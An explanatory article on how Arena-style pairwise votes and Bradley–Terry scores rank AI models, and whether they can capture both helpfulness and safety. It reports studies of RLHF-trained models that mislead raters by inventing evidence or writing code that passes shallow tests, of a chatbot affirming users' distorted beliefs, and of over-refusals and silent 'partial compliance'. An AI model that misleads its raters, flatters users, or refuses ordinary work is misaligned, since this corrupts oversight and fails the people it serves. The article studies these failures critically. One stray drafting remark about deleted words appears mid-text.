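# Can pairwise human judgments rank AI models on safety and helpfulness at once?

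## How pairwise votes become a ranking of models

In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, or calls a tie. Companies and researchers who work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these judgments and use a statistical model from the 1950s to turn them into one score per AI model. People can make these comparisons without an answer key, which is useful because much of what they ask a chatbot for, such as a wedding speech or advice about a landlord, has no single correct answer.

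People want at least two things from an AI model: answers that do what they asked and do no harm. Whether pairwise comparisons can rank models on both depends on how the votes are turned into the published ranking. The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a company with a public website for comparing AI models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and other universities launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later called LMArena. Arena's (2026) text leaderboard, published on November 22, listed 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes.

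### One vote on Arena

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and two models answer side by side with their names hidden. Arena instructs visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs" (*How It Works*). After the vote, the site reveals both names, and it draws two new models for the next prompt (*How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*). Votes that people cast after learning the models' names do not count toward the ranking (*FAQ*).

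*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. A visitor who could not choose between the two models after one exchange could keep chatting until a winner emerged, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The builders supplied no prompts because they wanted the mixture of requests that people really make. Safety is seldom at stake in these requests. Between April 2023 and January 2024, an automated filter from OpenAI flagged 3% of them as unsafe. Such a filter misses many requests where safety matters, such as a question about mixing two medicines, so 3% is only a rough guide to how often a vote could depend on safety.

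Arena's instruction doesn't specify which quality to judge, so each vote is an *overall vote*, a comparison on a general question such as "which answer is better?". An *attribute question* is about one quality, as in "which answer is safer?".

Chiang and colleagues asked visitors to compare answers rather than mark each one out of ten because a large crowd of users will not share a grading standard. One person may give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine, and the same person may mark more harshly after a run of good answers. In a comparison, the voter applies the same standard to both answers, so most of their generosity or strictness cancels out. But the vote doesn't record how good or bad either answer is, so a vote for the less dangerous of two dangerous answers looks the same as a vote for the better of two harmless ones.

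Arena does not use every vote. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists filters that remove conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name (under 4% of votes), thin out prompts that many people submit word for word (about 10%), and drop users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into blind comparisons, and in May it began counting those votes. These comparisons have longer and harder prompts, but they also introduced a bias toward the answer on the left, which Arena now estimates and subtracts. Arena's newer measures for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, rely less on votes (see the later section).

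### Thurstone's noisy impressions

The theory that turns such choices into numbers began in psychology. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that can't be measured physically, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* he supposed that each specimen sets off a "discriminal process" in the observer, which can be thought of as an impression. The same specimen can strike the same person as slightly better on one occasion than on another, so its place on the scale is the average of its impressions over many occasions. An observer who compares two specimens picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment.

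If the two sets of impressions overlap, the weaker specimen will sometimes win, and how often it wins reveals how far apart the two averages are. Let the impressions of specimen i follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean m_i and standard deviation d_i, and let the impressions of different specimens vary independently. Then

P(i beats j) = Φ( (m_i − m_j) / √(d_i² + d_j²) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

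In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone works through an example with three handwriting specimens. The average impression of B is one of A's standard deviations above the average impression of A, and the standard deviation for B is 1.5 times that for A. In units of A's standard deviation, the difference in means is 1 and the combined spread is √(1 + 2.25), or about 1.80, which gives a ratio of 0.55. On the normal curve, that ratio corresponds to 71% of judgments favoring B.

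Thurstone's method can measure the distance between two items only because observers' judgments are inconsistent. If every observer preferred B to A every time, the votes would fix their order but put no upper limit on the distance between them. Each scale is also defined by the single attribute that observers judged, such as excellence of handwriting, weight, or shade of gray. When people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better overall, each voter decides what "better" means, so the votes don't measure a single attribute.

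### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the model that Arena uses today. It gives each competitor i a single score s_i, and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the stronger side a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Agresti (1992) writes the same model in terms of odds, using the example of a panel of tasters who compare brands of chardonnay two at a time. The logarithm of the odds that one brand beats another is the difference between their scores. If the difference between two impressions follows a logistic curve instead of a normal curve, which has nearly the same shape, Thurstone's account yields the Bradley–Terry formula. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* recounts how food technologists, market researchers and sports statisticians used paired comparisons,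 long before the method was applied to chatbots.

Analysts have to estimate the scores from the votes, usually by maximum likelihood. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each vote, and analysts choose the set that makes the product of these probabilities largest. If there are only two models and A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(60/40), or 0.41. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Analysts therefore have to fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting one model's score to zero.

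With three or more models, the scores generally cannot match every pairwise result exactly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 60 comparisons out of 100. Odds multiply along a Bradley–Terry scale, so the first two results imply that A should beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. Since A actually beats C 60% of the time, no three scores can reproduce all three results. The maximum-likelihood scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Here they are 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C, which give win rates of 57% for each neighboring pair and 63% for A against C. The order is correct, but all three win rates are off by about three percentage points.

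Real votes also depart from the one-score model, as a later section shows. To allow for this, Arena's statisticians, Chiang and colleagues, define each model's score as its best-fitting Bradley–Terry score and compute margins of error that remain valid even if the Bradley–Terry assumptions are false. The leaderboard's margins therefore show how precisely the best-fitting score is estimated, but not whether one score per model is enough.

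Some pairs of models are compared far more often than others, so an unweighted fit would let those pairs dominate the ranking. Arena therefore weights each comparison in inverse proportion to how often comparisons of its kind occur. Its policy, updated in April 2026, also requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before a model is listed.

Ties need a convention, because the Bradley–Terry formula allows only a win or a loss. Arena extended the model by counting a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. That treats a tie as evidence that the two models are equally strong, and often it may be evidence about the prompt. Tang is below

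(The double-bracketed words just above are a drafting slip and should be deleted.)

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, 2025) found that draws were 37% more likely on prompts rated very easy and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. Two models of quite different strength will both correctly name the capital of France, and the resulting tie still moves their scores closer together.

### From scores to points

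The four-digit figures on the leaderboard come from chess. Arena began in 2023 with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players and which predicts results from the gap between two ratings R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The original Elo system adjusts both players' ratings after every game, so recent games count more than old ones. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. Most AI models stay fixed after release, and Arena has the complete record of votes, so in December 2023 it switched to fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes at once. The order of the votes doesn't affect these scores, and they were more stable than the earlier ratings.

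Arena kept the chess-style scale. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe the conversion, multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, as purely cosmetic. The factor of 400 applies to scores in base-10 logarithms. One unit of the natural-logarithm scores in the formula above equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points.

On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (High) led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (High) was seventh with 1,503. The 24-point gap implies odds of 10^(24/400), or about 1.148 to 1, in the leader's favor. Its expected win rate against Claude, meaning the share of comparisons it wins with a tie counted as half a win, is therefore 1.148/2.148, or about 53.4%.

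| Gap in points | Odds for the higher model | Implied win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51.0% |
| 24 | 1.15 to 1 | 53.4% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 222 | 3.59 to 1 | 78.2% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

The top two models were seven points apart that day. The leader was 222 points ahead of Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, which should still win more than one in five comparisons against the leader.

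IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from a Chinese technology news site, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 ± 10 from 4,262 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 ± 3 from 84,188 votes. Within these margins of error, the gap could be as small as 11 points or as large as 37, which puts Gemini's expected win rate against Claude between 51.6% and 55.3%. Arena also reports the range of ranks that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Only two models have intervals entirely above that of Claude Opus 4.6, so it is listed seventh but could rank as high as third.

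LMArena's *Arena-Rank* made public code that can include features of an answer's style in the fit, and Arena uses this option for its style-controlled leaderboards. On those leaderboards, a predicted win rate such as 53.4% applies to two answers that match on those features, and it can differ from the raw share of votes.

### Helpfulness, safety and engagement

*Helpfulness* is how well an answer does what the user asked for. *Safety* (called harmlessness in some studies) is how well an answer avoids causing or enabling harm to the user or anyone else. *Engagement* is how much people like an answer or keep using a model, whether or not it serves them.

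The more helpful answer is often also the safer one. Suppose a user writes, "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for my back?" One answer warns that taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of serious bleeding, and suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives. The other assures the user that a few tablets will be fine. The warning is more helpful, because the user wanted to know whether the combination was all right, and it is also safer. The other answer may still be more engaging if the user was hoping for a yes and enjoys being reassured.

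Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's messages without the partner finding out. One answer gives working steps for hiding monitoring software on the partner's phone. The other is a *refusal*, an answer that declines all or part of a request. The steps are more helpful by the definition above, and the refusal is safer. On Arena, only the user who wrote the prompt votes on the two answers, not the partner who would be harmed.

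### Three readings of the question

Whether pairwise judgments can rank models on safety and helpfulness at once is a question with three readings, and later sections test each.

A single ranking from overall votes can be right about both helpfulness and safety only where the two qualities put the models in the same order. If one model is more helpful and another is safer, any ranking that separates them is wrong about one quality. Using the leaderboard as a guide to both qualities therefore means assuming that Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 24 points, is both more helpful and safer.

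The published score blends helpfulness and safety, but overall votes might still contain enough information to recover both. A 24-point lead might combine a large advantage in helpfulness with a smaller deficit in safety, and a better statistical model might separate the two. This would work only if the two quantities are *identifiable*, meaning that enough data of this kind would determine them. If they are not, collecting more overall votes will not solve the problem.

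The third reading replaces the overall vote with separate votes on which answer is more helpful and which is safer. The analyst then fits a separate Bradley–Terry score to each set of votes. This restores the single attribute that Thurstone's scale requires, provided that raters can judge an answer's safety independently of how much they like it and know enough to recognize a dangerous answer.

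## What one overall vote can and cannot reveal about two qualities

A voter choosing between two chatbot answers may weigh helpfulness against safety, but the vote records only which answer the voter preferred. Analysts may be able to infer each quality from many votes, depending on how voters combine the two. The simplest assumption is that voters add them together.

### A vote as a weighted sum

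Give each model i a helpfulness h_i and a safety s_i, and let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that raters put on helpfulness. Then

log-odds that A beats B = w(h_A − h_B) + (1 − w)(s_A − s_B)

If the overall vote gives helpfulness a weight of w = 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and A leads B by 1 on helpfulness but trails by 1 on safety, the log-odds of A winning a vote are 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so A wins about 60% of the votes.

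The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes perfectly, with w·h_i + (1 − w)·s_i as each AI model's score. So a good fit with one score per model is not evidence that voters care about only one quality.

An analyst who sees only the 60% has one equation with three unknowns (the helpfulness gap, the safety gap and the weight), so very different pairs of models can produce the same 60%.

| Weight on helpfulness | A's helpfulness lead | A's safety lead | Log-odds for A |
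| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −5 | 0.4 |

In the second row, A is better on both qualities. In the third, A is safer but less helpful, and in the last, it is far more dangerous than B.

Adding more models doesn't help. Suppose the analyst has so many votes that every model's overall score v_i is known exactly. Pick any weight strictly between 0 and 1, and any helpfulness numbers at all, even the leaderboard turned upside down. Then set

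s_i = (v_i − w·h_i) / (1 − w)

With these safety values, w·h_i + (1 − w)·s_i equals v_i for every model, so the invented qualities predict every win rate exactly as well as the true ones. With ten models, the votes determine nine gaps between overall scores, but the analyst wants nine helpfulness gaps, nine safety gaps and a weight. Overall votes therefore cannot identify the order of the models on either helpfulness or safety.

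If overall votes reflect a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, a model that trails overall cannot lead on both, because leading on both would put it ahead overall. On that assumption, Gemini 4 Carbon's 24-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 means that voters do not see Claude as both more helpful and safer. The lead supports no stronger conclusion about either quality.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) prove a more general version. They model a person who judges an automated system by several weighted priorities. If the person can judge each case by each priority separately, and always chooses one side, then their choices are identical to those of someone who gives each answer a single score, so comparisons alone can't show whether a person is balancing several values or has only one.

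The weighted sum also can't distinguish a hard choice from indifference. If A leads by 3 on helpfulness and trails by 3 on safety, and the weights are equal, the log-odds are zero, as they would be for two identical answers. Flanigan and Si avoid this by adding up the reasons for each side separately, which separates conflict, where both sides have strong reasons, from indifference, where both have weak ones. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Arena's "tie" and "both are bad" buttons don't make this distinction, since neither means that each answer is much better on a different quality.

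So far w has been a fixed number, but real raters differ in it, and one rater's weight may also vary. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose between texts, then secretly swapped their choices, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. People can miss a swap and still have had a real preference, so this is weaker evidence about choices where one answer is obviously dangerous. But judgments of harm are unstable too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct a preference on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

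Overall votes could also depend on how hard the answers are to compare. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) presents an economic model in which larger trade-offs between attributes make a comparison harder. If people choose more randomly when a comparison is hard, votes between a much safer answer and a much more helpful one will split more evenly than a weighted sum of the two qualities predicts.

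### What would separate the two qualities

The most direct remedy is to ask raters which model is more helpful and which is safer, as well as which is better overall. The three answers give three equations for three unknowns: the helpfulness gap, the safety gap, and the weight w that raters put on helpfulness, with 1 − w on safety. Suppose 73% of raters say A is more helpful, a gap of 1 in log-odds, and 27% say A is safer, a gap of −1. If A wins 60% of overall votes, a gap of 0.4, then w − (1 − w) = 0.4, so w is 0.7.

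Another way is to choose prompts where the responses differ in only one quality. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) explains that in an additive model, people can ignore any criterion on which two options are equal. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) notes that infinitely many models generally fit the same set of preferences, and it uses questions that allow some attributes to be left out.

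If two chatbots each write a wedding speech, the speeches will usually differ in helpfulness and hardly at all in safety. The log-odds that A wins the vote are then w(h_A − h_B), which gives the right order on helpfulness for any positive w, although the size of the gap remains unknown. Prompts on which both answers help equally, but one adds a needless danger, would give the order on safety in the same way. The analyst then has two rankings without learning w. This assumes that a model's safety on the chosen prompts carries over to others, but a model that answers safely about medicines may not do so about stalking.

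Analysts can also measure each quality separately from the vote and see how well it predicts the vote. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians compare answers from 13 models to medical prompts and rate each answer from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria. In 46% of the 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings, the clinician rated the chosen answer no more harmless than the rejected one.

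Clinicians preferred the answer they rated more harmless in 54% of comparisons and the one they rated less harmless in only 4%. When the ratings differed, the preferred answer was therefore the one rated more harmless about 93% of the time. In the other 42% of comparisons, the two answers had equal harmlessness ratings, so something else decided the vote. These ties make up most of the 46% behind Elhassan and colleagues' conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for safety. The same clinician gave both the vote and the ratings, so a general liking for one answer may also have raised its harmlessness rating.

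The study also shows why outside measurements may not be enough. Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict the votes from different sets of features, using a measure of fit that is 0 for a model with no information and 1 for a perfect one. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.55, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.59. All the features combined reached only 0.73, so the two sets overlap in much of what they predict. When good qualities occur together, it is hard to tell from a regression which ones voters rewarded. Separating their effects requires many comparisons in which the safer answer is worse in other ways.

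Outside information can be useful even if it isn't a rating. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, suspected that Arena votes between closely related models are more lopsided than the models' scores imply. They could not test this with votes alone, because a separate adjustment for every pair would be impossible to distinguish from the scores. They therefore sorted the pairs by family before looking at any votes and estimated one adjustment for each kind of relationship. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times what the scores implied. An analyst who wanted to find safety in overall votes would also need information about safety from another source.

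### How ordinary prompts outvote hazardous ones

Most prompts do not put safety at stake, and this limits how much it can affect a ranking even when voters judge it perfectly. If p is the share of prompts that are hazardous, then

overall win rate = (1 − p) × win rate on ordinary prompts + p × win rate on hazardous prompts

Suppose 2% of prompts are hazardous (p = 2%) and two models face the same opponents. The first wins 51% of ordinary prompts and loses every hazardous one, so its overall win rate is 0.98 × 51% = 49.98%. The second wins 49% of ordinary prompts and every hazardous one, so its overall win rate is 0.98 × 49% + 2% = 50.02%. On Arena's scale they would be about 0.3 points apart, well within even the 3-point margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard would show them as tied despite their opposite results on hazardous prompts.

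If 2% of prompts are hazardous, a model with a 50% win rate that begins to lose every comparison on those prompts falls to 49%, which lowers its rating by about 7 points. It can regain those points by raising its win rate on ordinary prompts to 51.02%. The table gives the rating loss and the required win rate for other shares of hazardous prompts.

| Hazardous share of prompts | Points lost by losing all of them | Ordinary win rate that makes up the loss |
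| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 50.05% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.2 | 50.2% |
| 2% | 7 | 51.0% |
| 3% | 10 | 51.5% |
| 10% | 35 | 55.6% |

The 3% row matches the share of early Arena prompts that OpenAI's filter flagged. Some serious situations are much rarer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of a mental health crisis or an abusive relationship. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality, for instance because the model confirmed a user's story of being persecuted. If a model handled every conversation of that last kind worse than its rivals, it would lose only a third of a point.

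Each vote also counts the same whatever the stakes. A model loses no more for a fatal dose than for a flat joke.

More votes shrink the margins of error but do not change p. A leaderboard operator could add hazardous prompts, but then their choice of p would largely determine how much safety counts. A single average can also hide where the danger is. The clinicians rated 89.9% of answers about heart tracings as harmful or inaccurate, compared with 3.6% of those about reproductive health.

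### What raters cannot see in an answer

On a hazardous prompt, a rater can only respond to how safe the answers look. The s in the weighted sum therefore represents apparent safety, which can differ from actual safety.

Raters often can't check facts. A rater who doesn't know that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin may find two answers equally sensible, even though following one could put someone taking warfarin in hospital. References don't resolve this unless the rater checks them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced, and that the usual ways of collecting preferences skip this expensive step.

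The best-known experiment on this comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, usually by using a second model to predict their approval. Wen and colleagues applied it to a small model that answered questions about long stories, and in one version they trained the approval predictor on Arena votes. They then gave raters the story and three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. After training, raters approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The raters' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%.

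It rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a predictor built for the task, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming problems, where raters had ten minutes and could run the code. The trained models invented supporting evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests raters tend to try.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious flaws, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. According to their longer write-up, the training software cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482, so the model usually could not know the answer. The approval predictor did not see the story. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model that reasoned step by step, accuracy rose together with predicted approval. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did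 not repeat the human tests. Wen and colleagues replied that real raters also lack the time to check long documents.

The critique makes the experiment much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models, but it doesn't invalidate the measurements of the raters. Raters who had the story, a time limit and a cash bonus for being right still approved many false answers, and they did worse when the answers were more persuasive.

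Later work found a similar gap between approval and truth. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers earned the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, but the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations in which a person or an AI model argued for an answer, sometimes a false one. Arguments that included flattery had 1.8 times the odds of succeeding.

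Some harm only happens after the vote. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people to shop with help from a chatbot that knew product facts they couldn't see. Some used a chatbot trained on immediate approval, and others used one whose training feedback took account of how the purchase would turn out. Right after the conversation, participants rated the two chatbots 3.74 and 3.69 out of five. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Regret rates were 64% and 23%. Participants rated single chatbots rather than voting between pairs, and the harm was only a bad purchase. But an immediate vote between the two would probably have been close to even, and the effects of bad medical or financial advice can take much longer to appear.

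Other harm falls on people who have no vote. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the model's words and showed signs of regret, which suggests that people penalize harm once they notice it. The ratings came only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a more cautious reply.

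Voters may never see a rare failure. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 prompts. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,262 votes when it led the leaderboard, and with that many votes, the chance that no voter would have seen such an answer is 65%. With the 84,188 votes that Claude Opus 4.6 had, voters would see about eight such answers. If the model lost all eight of those votes, its win rate would fall by a hundredth of a percentage point.

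Finally, some faults show up only across many answers. A model might help one group of users with a legal problem and turn away another group with the same problem, and each answer could look reasonable by itself. Flanigan and Si show that comparisons can miss such concerns entirely. Suppose a rater wants two people to get one gift each. Asked only who should get the first gift, the rater has no reason to favor either person, because the right answer depends on who gets the second. Flanigan and Si prove that a rater with this kind of goal gives exactly the same answers as a rater without it.

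### The case for the overall vote

People can often recognize a good answer without being able to say what makes it good. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces the use of human feedback in AI to this fact. It also notes that most major papers on the method don't report how far raters agreed with each other. A checklist of helpfulness and safety could miss that an answer talks down to the user, or that it is correct but written for a specialist. Even the long list of features in the clinicians' study left part of their choices unexplained. Some of that part is surely noise, and some may be good judgment about things not on the list.

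Someone also has to weigh safety against helpfulness, because a person has to pick one assistant, and an answer that warns of every conceivable risk can be useless. If analysts publish separate scores, whoever combines them must choose a weight, and a sensible weight for questions about recipes would be dangerous for questions about drug doses. An overall vote lets the person who asked the question set the weight for that question.

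This argument is strongest when the voter can see the danger and would be the one harmed. For example, a patient who knows that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding is well placed to decide how much a warning is worth. Because the harm from secretly reading a partner's messages falls on the partner, the person who wants to read them is not well placed to make that decision.

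## How voters treat refusals and unsafe answers

When a chatbot refuses to explain how to secretly read a partner's messages, the person who asked votes on the refusal. In the votes Arena has released, refusals lose badly. It is harder to tell whether voters are penalizing safety, because many refusals prevent no harm.

### Refusals on Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with one prompt and two answers. Pasch left out longer conversations, where users might have been trying to talk a model out of refusing.

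In an *ethical refusal*, the model declines for legal, moral or safety reasons, for instance when a user asks how to hack a computer. In a *technical refusal*, it declines because of a limit on what it can do, such as having no access to today's gold price. In other answers, the model gives a disclaimer stating a concern or a limit but still attempts the task. Pasch counted refusals that gave both ethical and technical reasons as ethical.

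Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a small language model to label the rest. The model matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back for testing. It probably mislabeled some ordinary answers as refusals, which would make the penalty for refusing look smaller than it is.

| Kind of answer | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties as half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 36% | 33% | 31% | 51.5% |
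| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 52% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 45.5% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 35.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |

Win rates depend heavily on the opposing answer. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time, technical refusals 13%, and ethical disclaimers 27%. Disclaimers look as popular as ordinary answers in the table partly because some of them faced refusals. Voters therefore seem to penalize disclaimers too, though far less than refusals.

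Stronger models might refuse more or less often than weaker ones, so Pasch also ran a regression that adjusts for which models were competing, the length of each answer and its similarity to the prompt. Ethical refusals still won 37 percentage points less often than ordinary answers and lost 32 points more often. Technical refusals won 21 points less often and lost 16 points more often.

If ties count as half a win, the penalty for ethical refusals is about 35 percentage points of win rate. A model that refuses 3% of prompts on ethical grounds would lose about one percentage point overall, or 7 points on Arena's scale. A model that refuses 10% would lose about 24 Arena points, which is the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 4.6. These votes are from before 2025 and involve older models, so the penalty may have changed since.

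### Why a refusal can deserve to lose

Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer, and the model refuses because it won't help with killing. A voter is right to prefer an answer that gives the command, because this over-refusal is less helpful and no safer. In the weighted sum from the previous section, the safety gap is zero, so the refusal loses the vote on helpfulness alone.

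A refusal can even be the more dangerous of the two answers. If a toddler has just swallowed some pills and a parent asks how many would be harmful, replying only "I can't help with that" wastes time. A good answer would tell the parent to call poison control immediately.

A penalty on refusals therefore combines the penalty for refusing unnecessarily with the penalty for refusing when it prevented harm. Only the second would count as a penalty on safety. To separate them, Pasch ran the prompts behind the 2,655 ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged only 30% of them. The other 70% included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The filter misses some hazards, as noted earlier, but much of the refusal penalty comes from requests that few people would call dangerous.

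Voters were somewhat kinder to refusals of flagged prompts. These won 11% of comparisons, lost 43% and tied the rest, against 7% and 55% for unflagged prompts. Where the filter detected a request for help with something illegal, refusals won 15% and lost 34%. (Pasch's figures for violent and sexual prompts are identical to two decimal places despite very different sample sizes, so one row may be a copying error.)

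These numbers give a rough estimate of how much voters reward safety. Counting each tie as half a win, the log-odds of a refusal winning were −1.05 on unflagged prompts and −0.69 on flagged ones. If refusing an unflagged prompt makes nobody safer, and refusals are equally unhelpful on both kinds of prompt, the difference of 0.36 is the reward for safety. That reward would offset about a third of the penalty for being unhelpful.

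Pasch's breakdown by prompt may overstate how accepting voters are of refusals on flagged prompts, because it doesn't adjust for what the other model does. A flagged prompt probably makes the other model more likely to refuse too, and refusals do better against other refusals.

Flagged prompts also don't always lead to dangerous answers, and no adjustment to these data can fix that problem. A model might respond to a request about drugs with facts about their risks, and a voter who prefers those facts to a refusal has not clearly chosen the less safe answer. To show that voters punish safety, someone has to check how harmful the winning answers were.

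### The manner of a refusal

Voters can judge two refusals differently even when both withhold the same information. Among the ethical refusals in Pasch's data, those one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often. Refusals that stayed closer to the prompt's wording and topic also did better, by 1.6 percentage points per standard deviation. Longer refusals often give a reason or suggest an alternative, so voters may partly be rewarding real help.

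In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on different ways of refusing. They collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people in the United States, each of whom was given a series of requests with a motive to imagine. One request was for classic jokes, which the participant wanted either for a coffee-table book they were compiling (the benign version) or to offend people (the malicious version).

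Each participant saw all five kinds of response:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered something related
- "partial compliance", which gives general information but leaves out usable details, without mentioning that it does so
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The motive participants imagined having made very little difference by itself. Those who imagined a malicious motive reacted even more negatively to a justified refusal than those who imagined a benign motive did to an unjustified one.

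The last result is good evidence that people dislike being refused, but weak evidence about whether they want chatbots to comply with malicious requests when the answer would be dangerous. Zheng and colleagues had screened every response to make sure it contained nothing harmful, so participants who preferred the full answer were choosing a harmless list of jokes over a refusal. They were also playing a role.

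A vote against a flat refusal isn't necessarily a vote for disclosure, because a model could withhold the same details more tactfully and lose far fewer votes. But one way of doing this, partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues define it, is deliberately vague and doesn't mention that anything was left out. A user could mistake such a reply for a complete answer, which might be less safe than an honest refusal if the question is about drug doses.

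### Different judges, different penalties

Many developers now use AI judges because they are cheaper than human ones. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same Arena comparisons to two AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons when human voters judged them, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama did.

Those raw figures exaggerate the difference because the AI judges rarely called ties and so awarded more wins overall. Counting each tie as half a win gives a fairer comparison.

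| Win rate, ties as half | Human voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answers | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Technical refusals | 35.5% | 34% | 28.5% |
| Ethical refusals | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |

People would rather be told that a model can't help than get a refusal on ethical grounds, but both AI judges preferred the ethical refusals. Pasch suspects that the judges' preference comes from safety training, which teaches models to produce such refusals and perhaps to rate them highly, but did not test this explanation.

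Pasch takes no position on which judges are right, and these data can't show which are. An AI judge that rewards a refusal to tell a joke about lawyers isn't protecting anyone. The comparison does show that how refusals score depends heavily on who judges them. A developer who replaces human voters with GPT-4o changes those scores, perhaps without meaning to, and still doesn't measure harm.

### The taste for risky prompts

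A strict model can also lose votes to a weaker one that answers. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this by applying a discrete choice model to Arena data. This kind of model infers what people value from their choices, assuming that they pick the option they value most. The study jointly estimated how much users want to write risky prompts and how they choose between answers when a model may refuse.

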